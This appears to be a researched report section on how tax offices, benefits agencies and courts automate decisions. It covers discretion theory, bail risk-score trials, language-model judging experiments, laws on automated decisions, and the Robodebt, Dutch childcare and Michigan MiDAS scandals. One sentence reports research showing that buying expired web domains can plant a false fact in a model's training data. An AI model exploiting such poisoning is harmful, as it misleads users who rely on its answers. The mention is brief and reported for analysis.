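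Benefits offices and courts should gain more from this than tax agencies, which needed it less. Tax agencies can still use it, especially in disputes. The OECD reports that Brazil's AI Litigation Project groups similar tax appeals and suggests text to the officials handling them. GAO found that the IRS had 18 use cases in June 2025 for automating tasks such as transcribing, translating and reviewing documents, but only three were in operation.

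Governments were slow to start using generative AI. The OECD notes that only 61 of 1,343 AI use cases in a European Commission collection, or 4.5%, involved it. Those figures date from 2025 or earlier and are probably out of date, since the models have improved a great deal since then. They reflect how little agencies had tried and can't be used to judge what the software can do now.

Matching works because the report comes from an employer or a bank, and the taxpayer cannot edit it. When a claimant uploads a payslip, the evidence comes from the claimant, and a language model will copy the number from a forged payslip as accurately as from a real one, so the agency still needs someone independent to confirm the facts.

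A language model doesn't supply a right answer either. An agency can check whether the model copied the rent correctly by looking at the tenancy agreement, but it has no similar check on whether a claimant is too ill to work. Comparing the model's answer with two officials' decisions would measure only agreement, and the officials could both be making the same mistake.

The remaining obstacle is legal. A benefits office does not gain the right to receive a hospital's records just because it has a model that can read them. But once software can use messy records, an agency has more to gain from getting other agencies' files, so it has more reason to push against the limits on sharing.

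### The US drive to join up federal databases

Government agencies hold huge amounts of data but often can't share them with one another. The OECD found that some rules forbid sharing, officials don't understand other rules, and approval can take months. In *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 studies and checked their conclusions with 21 experts. They also listed isolated databases and unclear law among the obstacles to government AI. Even a single agency's data can be scattered. According to a document described by the magazine Money, the IRS has used more than 100 business systems and 700 methods to choose cases.

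Since 2025 the US government has tried to get past these barriers quickly. *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026) describes a chaotic process that began with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team, and moved on to agencies sharing data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Schwartz and Trujillo write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group that considers the consolidation unlawful, and judges have agreed in several cases.

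In June 2026 a federal judge blocked an overhauled central database of Americans' personal information and ruled that the Trump administration had acted unlawfully in creating it, according to WCBI's *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information* (2026).

The tax case shows how automation can conflict with secrecy law. After the Watergate scandal, Congress barred the IRS from giving taxpayer information to other agencies except under strict conditions. ICE requested the most recent address on file for up to 1.28 million people, and the IRS began processing the requests in July 2025. The law required ICE to supply an address for each taxpayer, but the IRS's procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number in an address field, even if it wasn't a real ZIP code. The IRS handed over 47,289 records before a judge stopped it, according to Raymond's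 *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026), a Reuters report.

On September 8, 2026, an appeals court upheld the block on data sharing between the IRS and ICE. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the practice "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". The administration had argued that the block hindered law enforcement, which she called a complaint for Congress. The court found that the arrangement likely breaks the law, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*, but the ruling concerns a preliminary injunction, so the case may not be over.

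The IRS's procedure needed no AI. It used a rule, like the one that finds undeclared interest, but the rule checked only whether a box contained the right number of digits, when the law required an actual address. When the IRS proposes more tax, an examiner looks at the case and the taxpayer gets a letter, but this procedure included no individual review. The same agency gave the same kind of data much weaker protection when the data went to another agency for another purpose.

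If the rulings stand, a tax agency will keep most of its data to itself, and immigration or benefits agencies won't be able to catch up simply by borrowing them. But that protection depends on statutes, which Congress can change, and on lawsuits, which tend to be filed after the data have moved. In October 2026 a federal court in New York ruled that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had broken the law by disclosing millions of employee records to DOGE, according to Trujillo's *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (2026). The court has not yet decided on a remedy, and the plaintiffs are still trying to have DOGE's copies deleted, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026).

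## Does official discretion slow automation?

A bank's report can show a tax agency that a woman left $1,500 of interest off her return, but not whether she forgot it or hid it. An official has to judge which it was and then decide whether to pursue a penalty. This kind of discretion is a common explanation for why courts automate less than tax offices. Rules-based software can only apply choices that people have made in advance, and judges make many of theirs case by case.

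### Theories of discretion

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of official discretion in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which covers police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have a lot of say over who gets a benefit or a penalty. He argued that these officials make policy, because no rule anticipates every case and because people with too many cases invent routines to get through them. According to Chang and Brewer (2022), Lipsky thought discretion was inevitable and came from coping with such dilemmas rather than from officials' own values. If he was right, software designed to remove officials' choices will still leave them some. For example, a caseworker still has to decide whether a claimant whose boyfriend stays four nights a week "lives alone", and the software will accept either answer.

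*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch agencies removed a great deal of discretion. Officials who awarded student grants once knew many of the applicants. They could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head could decide that a student who arrived by car didn't need a grant. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision, though they were still formally responsible for it. The computer was therefore making the decisions in practice several years before a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail and it began deciding without officials.

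In a street-level bureaucracy, officials handle cases in person. In a screen-level one, they work through a computer that limits their choices. In a system-level one, software handles routine cases while staff design the systems and deal with objections. Bovens and Zouridis expect an agency to move toward the system level if it is large and centralized, handles many similar cases, and applies laws written as if/then rules. A rule such as "if the parents earn less than this, pay that much" is easier to code than a list of interests for an official to weigh. Discretion then moves to the system's designers, who make the choices once for everybody. In one case, a Dutch court rejected the designers' reading of the rules on students' travel expenses.

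In *Bureaucracy* (1989), James Q. Wilson, another political scientist, sorted agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do and what the work achieves. He called a tax agency a production organization because managers can watch officials process returns and count the money that comes in. In a coping organization, such as a school, managers cannot easily observe the work or its results. Wilson was writing about management, but his distinction also matters for software, because an agency can automate with more confidence if it can describe the work and check the results.

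Justin Bullock argued in 2019 that AI suits tasks with little complexity or uncertainty and that people should keep the rest. That year, Matthew Young, Bullock and Jesse Lecy introduced the term "artificial discretion" for AI that supports or replaces an official's judgment. They thought it could make decisions cheaper and better but expected problems with fairness, management control and political acceptance.

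None of these writers made predictions for exactly the same three offices, so the table applies their reasoning.

| | Tax office | Disability office | Criminal court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsky | Officials keep real choices in audits | Caseworkers keep choices in how they read medical evidence | Judges and prosecutors keep choices throughout |
| Bovens and Zouridis | Software decides routine returns | Software checks earnings and records, and people assess the illness | Little automation unless legislators turn an offense into a fixed penalty |
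| Wilson | Early automation, since managers can check the results | Slower, since managers see the file but not whether the claimant could work | Procedure only, since nobody can measure whether a sentence was just |
| Bullock, Young and Lecy | Software for most cases | Software advises | Software informs the judge, and politics may block anything more |

All four accounts rank the offices in the same order, so the ranking can't show which account is right. They differ most on whether discretion is permanent. Lipsky considers it part of the job, while the Dutch agencies treated it as something a legislature could take away.

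### Courts and tax offices from the inside

Whole agencies differ in money, law and data as well as discretion, so tasks inside a single institution make a cleaner comparison.

German courts automated payment orders decades ago. A creditor who expects no dispute can apply for one instead of suing, and the court doesn't examine whether the debt exists. Software processes the application and produces the order. The debtor then has two weeks to object, and after an objection the case can go before a judge as an ordinary lawsuit. If the debtor doesn't respond, the creditor can obtain an enforcement order and send in a bailiff. Courts could automate this procedure for debts of any size because the law doesn't require them to judge anything until the debtor objects.

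The Netherlands went further with speeding. Until 1990 it was a criminal matter, and in principle a judge had to assess any case that the driver and the prosecutor hadn't settled. Parliament then moved most traffic offenses into administrative law. Cameras now record the license plate, and a central agency's computers send out the fine. The drawback was that under the new law, prosecutors could no longer reduce a fine if a traffic sign had been missing.

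The Dutch case also complicates any comparison between courts and tax agencies. When legislators reduce a type of case to fixed rules, they may also remove it from the courts, leaving judges with the harder cases. Courts will then seem slow to automate partly because other bodies now handle the tasks that were easiest to automate.

Tax agencies show the same division. Software can find undeclared interest by subtracting the amount on the return from the amount the bank reported, but it can't determine the value of a family bakery whose shares nobody has ever sold, and two competent appraisers may reach very different values. A gap in a return also doesn't prove that the taxpayer intended to cheat. US law reflects this difference by requiring a supervisor to approve most tax penalties in writing, but not those that software calculates automatically.

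Discretion therefore predicts quite well which tasks an institution automates. This pattern is weaker evidence that discretion slows automation, because automation also reduces discretion. Bovens and Zouridis observed that once an agency adopts computers, pressure grows to standardize its rules so that computers can do more. An agency with little discretion today may have had plenty before it bought the software.

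### What judges do with a risk score

Judges have wide discretion over whether to release an arrested person before trial, and many American courts also give them an advisory tool. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool uses a person's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or release on a signature.

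The researchers computed the tool's recommendation for every hearing but showed it to the judge in only about half of them, chosen at random. They could therefore see how often judges agreed with the tool without seeing its recommendation. The percentages below come from their counts of cases.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
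| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The 75.5% acceptance rate overstates the tool's influence, because judges who never saw its recommendation matched it 69.9% of the time. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points either way, and removed about a fifth of the disagreements. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, so the advice mainly affected which defendants had to pay rather than how many.

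It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody learns how a person who had to post bail would have behaved after release on a signature. The random design gets around this problem. Suppose judges without the tool release 75 of 100 people on a signature, and 60 of them behave while 15 get into trouble. If N of the 100 would have behaved had everyone been released, the judges made 15 mistakes by releasing people and N − 60 by demanding bail from people who would have behaved, for a total of N − 45. Suppose judges with the tool also release 75, of whom 61 behave and 14 don't. They make N − 47 mistakes. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out, and the tool has prevented two mistakes per 100 people.

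In Dane County the actual difference was about zero. Following the tool alone would have led to more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than the judges made, partly because it recommended bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. A language model deciding alone also did worse than the judges, though that test dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions, but some signs that the tool made judges more lenient toward women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

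These results fit the wider research. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies of risk scores in criminal justice, most of them American, and concludes that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override them. Stubbornness could be the reason, but judges also see things the software doesn't, including remorse or a gang tattoo, and things that ought not to matter, such as the person's manner.

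Many of the tools also give weak advice. Across studies of six pretrial tools, the usual measure of accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that, given one person who went on to miss court or reoffend and one who didn't, the tools ranked the pair correctly 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most are old statistical formulas, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one modern machine learning system in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The Wisconsin trial therefore shows that judges mostly relied on their own judgment when the advice was mediocre, but not what they would do with advice that was clearly better than their own judgment.

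Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model on New York bail cases and estimated that releasing people according to its predictions could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, but many also considered how serious the crime was. The model predicted only flight risk. Whether that makes it better than the judges depends on whether the judges were defying the legislature or softening a bad law.

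### Blame and checking

Interviews by Yu and Talwalkar's team in 2025 suggest that officials also weigh the personal consequences of using AI. One legal interviewee said that judges hesitate to rely on AI because a wrong decision could become a "political liability" if they later run for office. Another said that using ChatGPT for legal work had become a little shameful. Interviewees in medicine said that AI reached low-stakes administrative tasks first.

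If blame matters this much, a judge might refuse good advice on a simple question and accept it on a difficult one that nobody will notice. The interviews include a similar case, in which lawyers use AI to search case files for relevant documents, although relevance takes judgment and missing a document can lose a case. The lawyers can at least read the documents the tool finds, though not the ones it misses. A public health worker trusted AI with spreadsheet formulas because a wrong formula visibly fails.

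Tasks that require discretion are usually harder to check because they don't have one right answer. When a task requires discretion but is easy to check, or the reverse, the interviews suggest that ease of checking matters more for automation. With so few interviewees, this is little more than a hypothesis.

### Language models in the judge's chair

If discretion slows automation because software lacks judgment, better software should narrow the gap. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran have tested this by giving language models cases that other researchers had already given to real judges.

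*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges and, later, 91 law students had decided. The original researchers varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant was a repentant man working for reconciliation or one who mocked the tribunal. The judges favored the sympathetic defendant, although his character was legally irrelevant, and paid little attention to precedent. The students and GPT-4o followed precedent and largely ignored the defendant's character. When precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, the students in about 91% of cases and the judges in about 40%.

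In *Judge AI*, the fuller version of the study, Posner and Saran (2026) told the model to take sympathy into account, and then to rule as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should consider more than formal rules. Neither instruction made it favor the sympathetic defendant. They also reran the case 14 times with different settings and other models, and in 12 reruns the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

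Because American judges rarely hear war crimes appeals, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a car accident case instead. A passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain and other non-financial harm. Kansas law capped such awards at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the judge had to choose which state's law applied. Half the versions of the case were set in a court in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. The other half were set in South Dakota, which has a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experiment treated that as the state where both people lived.

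This is close to a direct test of discretion, because a standard allows more discretion than a rule. In the table, the judges' figures for each state are averages over the four versions of the case set in that state.

| | Wyoming (rule) | South Dakota (standard) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 federal judges followed the law | about 77% | about 45% | 52% |
| GPT-5 followed the law | 100% | 100% | 100% |

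Judges strayed further from the law where it gave them more discretion. They applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%, apparently because they thought the cap was unfair to a badly injured woman. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, while two weaker models did so only 50% of the time.

The 200 GPT-5 runs behind the perfect scores show how consistent one model is, and they aren't equivalent to 200 judges. The human judges had 50 minutes and no law clerks. The gap in Wyoming is harder to excuse, but Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota judges were wrong, because the standard there lists several factors and allows exceptions. If they are right, GPT-5 treated a standard as a rule, and a judge who applied Kansas law in South Dakota may have used discretion the law gave her.

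Sentencing raises the same difficulty more sharply, because no sentence is demonstrably correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the judges' average sentence as a benchmark and found that every model came closer to it than the judges did. That shows consistency, which matters to defendants whose sentences would otherwise depend on which judge they drew, but it is weaker evidence of good judgment. If three judges choose two, three and seven years, software that always answers "four" matches the average exactly without using any facts of the case.

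The legal scholars Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, even for interpreting a word in a contract. In a 2025 experiment cited by Posner and Saran, some models gave inconsistent answers to the same legal question up to half the time. Those models are now old, and GPT-5's answers did not vary across its 200 runs. Manipulation is a more lasting worry. One speaker at a panel described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* cited Google research in which $60 spent on expired web domains was enough to plant a false fact in a model's training data.

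Experiments also give the model a finished case file, which someone has to assemble in real cases. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined 1,304 papers on tests of AI agents and found no test that met all their criteria for government work, such as realistic tasks and measures of fairness. They also note that discretionary decisions take up only a small share of officials' time. An agent that does the remaining, supposedly clerical work still chooses which evidence goes into a summary and how to present it. An agency could therefore leave every formal decision to its officials and still give the agent a good deal of discretion.

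The best models now apply settled law to a complete file at least as well as federal judges, and considerably better on these tests. Lack of ability therefore no longer explains why courts keep such work for people. The experiments can't show whether models or judges are better at choosing among several lawful outcomes, because nobody agrees on what a good choice is.

### Whether a person should judge

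The objection to AI judges is increasingly about who has the right to decide. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, commented on a district judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI in his work on an election-law case. The court quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. It also worried that the public would come to believe that judges outsource their decisions, a concern that would remain even if the AI were always right.

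Posner has made the fullest version of the argument, including in an April 2026 lecture summarized in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He points out that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but this is also true of people. In the war crimes experiment, the judges' votes varied with the defendant's character, and none of them mentioned it in their explanations.

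His argument from institutions is stronger. Judges sit in a hierarchy, respond to social and political pressure, and differ in experience and values. When one judge makes a bad decision, another may make a better one in the next case, and the law can develop out of the disagreement. A single model in every courtroom would make the same bad decision everywhere. Posner and Saran add that voters are unlikely to accept judgment by a machine without the kind of influence over it that appointing judges gives them. This is a guess about public opinion, but it matches Young, Bullock and Lecy's warning that politics could stop AI from taking over discretion even where it improved decisions.

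In a close case that the law doesn't settle, Posner wants "a human to flip the coin", so that people can argue about the result and criticize the person who chose it. He doesn't claim that the human would choose better.

People don't seem to demand a human decision-maker everywhere. Germans accept payment orders from software, and Dutch drivers pay fines that no official has considered. In both cases people who object can reach a human, but most never try. Posner and Saran propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which software would resolve low-stakes disputes governed by mechanical rules and human judges would review its decisions. Posner also thinks AI may catch on in private arbitration before it does in courts. The American Arbitration Association already has an AI platform. Parties to an arbitration have usually agreed to the procedure by contract, so the question of who has the right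 to judge them is less pressing.

Concern for legitimacy protects officials' formal authority better than their actual control over decisions. Some jurisdictions reserve judging to humans, but a rule about who signs a decision can't control what the signer relied on. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of judging in which AI helps write the opinion while the judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. Posner expects judges to rely on AI more and more behind the scenes, and not always to admit it. If the public objects to the appearance of outsourcing, judges have a reason not to disclose it. Dutch grant officials in the early 1980s were also formally responsible for every decision, though by then they were mostly pressing a button.

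## What does the law allow, and who pays for mistakes?

The law determines whether software may make a decision, who can overturn that decision, and who pays if it was wrong. A benefits agency can have clear permission to let a computer decide and still owe enormous sums for its mistakes, as Australia's did.

### Statutes that let a computer decide

Germany has allowed fully automated tax assessment since January 2017. Under section 155(4) of its Fiscal Code, a tax office may make, correct or cancel an assessment entirely by computer as long as nothing in the case calls for an official. A taxpayer who fills in the return's field for extra information takes her case out of automatic processing. A risk-management system also picks out doubtful returns for officials to check by hand, according to the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*. The system's technical details are secret,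 presumably because they would show tax evaders what to avoid.

Legal permission alone hasn't produced much automation. Germany has allowed software to complete income tax cases without an official since 2017, but it completed only 12.9% of cases this way in 2022 and 16.7% in 2024, according to a government reply in the Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025).

Australia and Britain allow computers to make benefit decisions. Section 6A of Australia's *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which then count as the head's own. Australia's *National Health Act 1953* contains a similar power, provided the programs stay under the official's control.

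In Britain, section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* lets either an official or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" make a benefit decision. Parliament has extended the section to cover new benefits as it created them, including universal credit and the personal independence payment for disabled people. A computer may therefore decide a disability claim on the same legal terms as a pension claim, so this statute doesn't explain any difference in how far Britain has automated the two.

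These laws give software formal authority by making an official answerable for it. If the woman with the missing payslip lived in Leeds, a refusal that nobody had read could still be valid.

### Rules that keep judging for people

Constitutions protect the role of judges in general terms. Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to judges, and the US Constitution gives it to courts whose judges keep their posts "during good Behaviour". The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. The drafters had no reason to mention software. A government that wanted an automated court could argue that a tribunal need not consist of people. But it would struggle to show that the tribunal was independent, because a ministry or a company would have to write, update and pay for the software.

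French law is more explicit and bars courts from basing a ruling about someone's conduct on automated processing of personal data that evaluates aspects of that person's personality.

Such rules protect the judging of disputes, which is only part of what courts do. German civil procedure law, for example, expressly allows courts to automate payment orders.

The clearest recent rules come from England and Wales. On October 9, 2026, the judiciary published a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, committing itself to a "cautious but positive" approach. AI may support judicial decisions but may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (2026). The responsible judge must review, verify and approve any AI-generated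 material and remains fully accountable for it. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access switched off. A steering group under the lead judge for AI must assess each new product or use before it goes ahead.

The statement is a policy that senior judges set for the courts, so they can change it without Parliament. It complements the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which judges first issued in December 2023 and updated twice in 2025. The statement also leaves AI plenty of room to influence a case without deciding it. Pilots have covered transcribing, summarizing, analyzing documents and building chronologies. A judge who approves an AI-built chronology is accountable for it, but she would have to reread the file to notice that an important phone call was missing.

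| Decision | Can software make it alone? | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| German tax assessment | Yes, unless the case calls for an official | Statute |
| Australian social security decision | Yes | Statute |
| British benefit decision | Yes | Statute |
| German payment order | Yes, and an objection can bring in a judge | Statute |
| Court judgment in England and Wales | No | Judges' own policy |

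Legislatures have allowed tax and benefits agencies to automate decisions in ways that judges in contested cases cannot. This difference matches the common account of which public bodies automate, but legislatures may have given permission where automation was already easy, as the Dutch did with student grants.

### The European ban on solely automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Article 22 makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, or when EU or national law authorizes it and protects the person's rights. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human step in, give their side, and contest the decision.

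The exception for authorizing laws makes the ban weaker against governments than against companies, because a government with a majority can pass such a law itself. In a reply published by the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the state's finance ministry lists Article 22 among the legal bases for its automated tax processing. The processing doesn't rest on consent, so taxpayers can't opt out by withholding it.

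In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what counts as an automated decision. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-rating company, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to answer for the refusal, since the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA hadn't made the decision.

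The ruling gives de facto authority legal weight, so a benefits office can't escape Article 22 by adding an "accept" button if its caseworkers nearly always press it. To prove that they do, a claimant would need evidence of how caseworkers treat the recommendations, which offices rarely record. In February 2025 the court also ruled that a person can demand an understandable explanation of how a system used her data. A legislature can still authorize automated decisions, as long as the law includes safeguards.

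Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and then loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows solely automated decisions if the organization tells people about the decision, lets them comment on it and contest it, and provides human review on request. The stricter rules still apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records. The change probably matters most to bodies without their own statute allowing automated decisions. Benefit decisions have had such a statute since 1998. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a decision may still count as solely automated if a caseworker approves it without reading the case.

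### The AI Act's delayed rules for courts and benefits

The high-risk list in the EU's AI Act includes both AI that helps courts research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and AI that public bodies use to judge eligibility for essential benefits or to reduce or reclaim them. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current wording. High-risk systems are legal, but they need testing, documentation and human oversight, and public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using one. A recital, an explanatory passage without binding force, adds that a human must make the final decision in a court case.

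Tax offices face lighter rules. Ordinary tax assessment isn't on the high-risk list, and a recital excludes the administrative work of tax and customs authorities from the strict law enforcement category.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to take effect for courts and benefits on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Public bodies have until August 2, 2030 to bring older systems into compliance, so a benefits office that installs a fraud model in 2026 could run it for about four years before the duties apply, unless it significantly changes the design. The Act's outright bans, including one on some forms of social scoring,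 have applied since February 2025.

The AI Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on arithmetic, so a similar scheme in Europe would probably fall outside the Act, though the GDPR would still cover it.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's welfare agency ran a program popularly known as Robodebt from a 2015 pilot until late 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The agency took each person's annual earnings from the tax office, divided them evenly across the year, and compared the average with the income the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains. If the average was higher, the agency treated the difference as a debt.

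Suppose a man receives a benefit for 13 fortnights while he has no work. He then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming and works for the other 13. His benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for each dollar he earns above A$100. The real rates were slightly more complicated. He earned A$26,000 in the year, so averaging gives him an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight.

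| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$600 | A$600 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

He owes nothing but gets a bill for A$5,850. Another man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, claimed for the same 13 fortnights and hid his wages would owe that amount. The tax record shows A$26,000 for both, so software with only the annual total can't tell them apart. The annual total works for income tax, which is calculated yearly, but the benefit depended on income in each fortnight.

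Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analyzed the data for the later public inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging in effect assumed stable earnings all year. It was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide. Officials had used averaging before, but "relatively seldom" and usually with the person's agreement, according to the inquiry's findings quoted in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips from years before.

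Section 6A let the agency use computers to make decisions, but it didn't change the rules for calculating income. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) found that the scheme broke those rules and produced inaccurate results. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

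The robodebt scheme affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent. In 2020 the government settled a class action and agreed to cancel every debt that relied on averaging. People in the class action received about A$112 million in 2022. After the inquiry found new evidence, the claimants appealed and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, which the Federal Court approved on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The new deal also includes up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs, bringing its total to A$548.5 million, according to SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*.

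RNZ (2025) reports a total of A$2.4 billion. That figure adds up if it includes the two rounds of compensation and the A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts that a Federal Court judge described when approving the first settlement. Much of the total is therefore money the government refunded or stopped demanding. The lasting cost to taxpayers is smaller, but the savings were also smaller than projected. The Commission's report has a chapter on the scheme's costs, including the "unreality" of its projected savings.

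### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and SyRI

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits to parents in advance, and parents have to cover part of the childcare cost themselves. For years, if a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her whole share, officials reclaimed the entire year's benefit. Someone who received €10,000 and could document €900 of a €1,000 contribution could have to repay all €10,000. Officials treated many of these parents as fraudsters and refused them payment plans.

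From 2013, a machine learning model helped choose whom to investigate by scoring applications for risk, and officials checked the highest scorers by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and how officials received no explanation for a high score. Without an explanation, their review of every flagged file helped little. The ruinous sums came from the all-or-nothing rule, which officials also applied to parents the model had never flagged.

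Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The government promised each victim at least €30,000, and the repair program has cost billions. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, but that €6.45 million only moved from one part of the state to another.

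Dutch judges stopped a related system at a much earlier stage. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined data on work, taxes, housing, debts and other matters to flag people for fraud investigations, and the government used it in poorer neighborhoods. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because nobody outside the government could check how the system reached its results. The government didn't appeal.

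The plaintiffs challenged the statute itself, so they did not have to wait for hundreds of thousands of people to receive a false bill, and the court did not have to decide whether SyRI had been wrong about anyone. But the ruling bound the government only on that law. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a new law on data sharing between public bodies, which critics call "Super SyRI".

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

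The US state of Michigan gave software more authority than the Australian or Dutch agency did. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' reports with their employers'. When the figures conflicted, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked. If she didn't answer within ten days, the system issued a finding of fraud with no official involved. The penalty was four times the disputed amount plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

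Like Robodebt, the system could spread a person's earnings evenly over a period even if they had worked for only part of it. It also made findings of fraud, which arithmetic can't support because fraud requires intent. A mismatch of $300 might come from a lie, a typing error or an employer's mistake.

Michigan used the system to accuse about 40,000 people of fraud before it stopped the automatic findings in 2015. A state review of 22,427 cases decided by software alone found no fraud in 93% of them. Michigan refunded people, and in 2022 its highest court ruled that victims could sue the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state then settled for $20 million, or about $500 per person if split among everyone accused.

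| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What software did | Calculated debts | Ranked applications for checking | Found fraud and set penalties |
| Start of the software | 2015 | 2013 | 2013 |
| People harmed | More than 440,000 billed | Tens of thousands of parents | About 40,000 accused |
| Government agreed to compensation | 2020, then more in 2025 | 2020 | 2022 |

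### Whether legal exposure slows adoption

Courts look like good evidence that the risk of losing in court slows automation. A losing party usually knows why she lost, may have a lawyer, and can appeal. Her opponent's lawyer also looks for errors. A judge who relied on a fake citation could expect somebody to find it within weeks.

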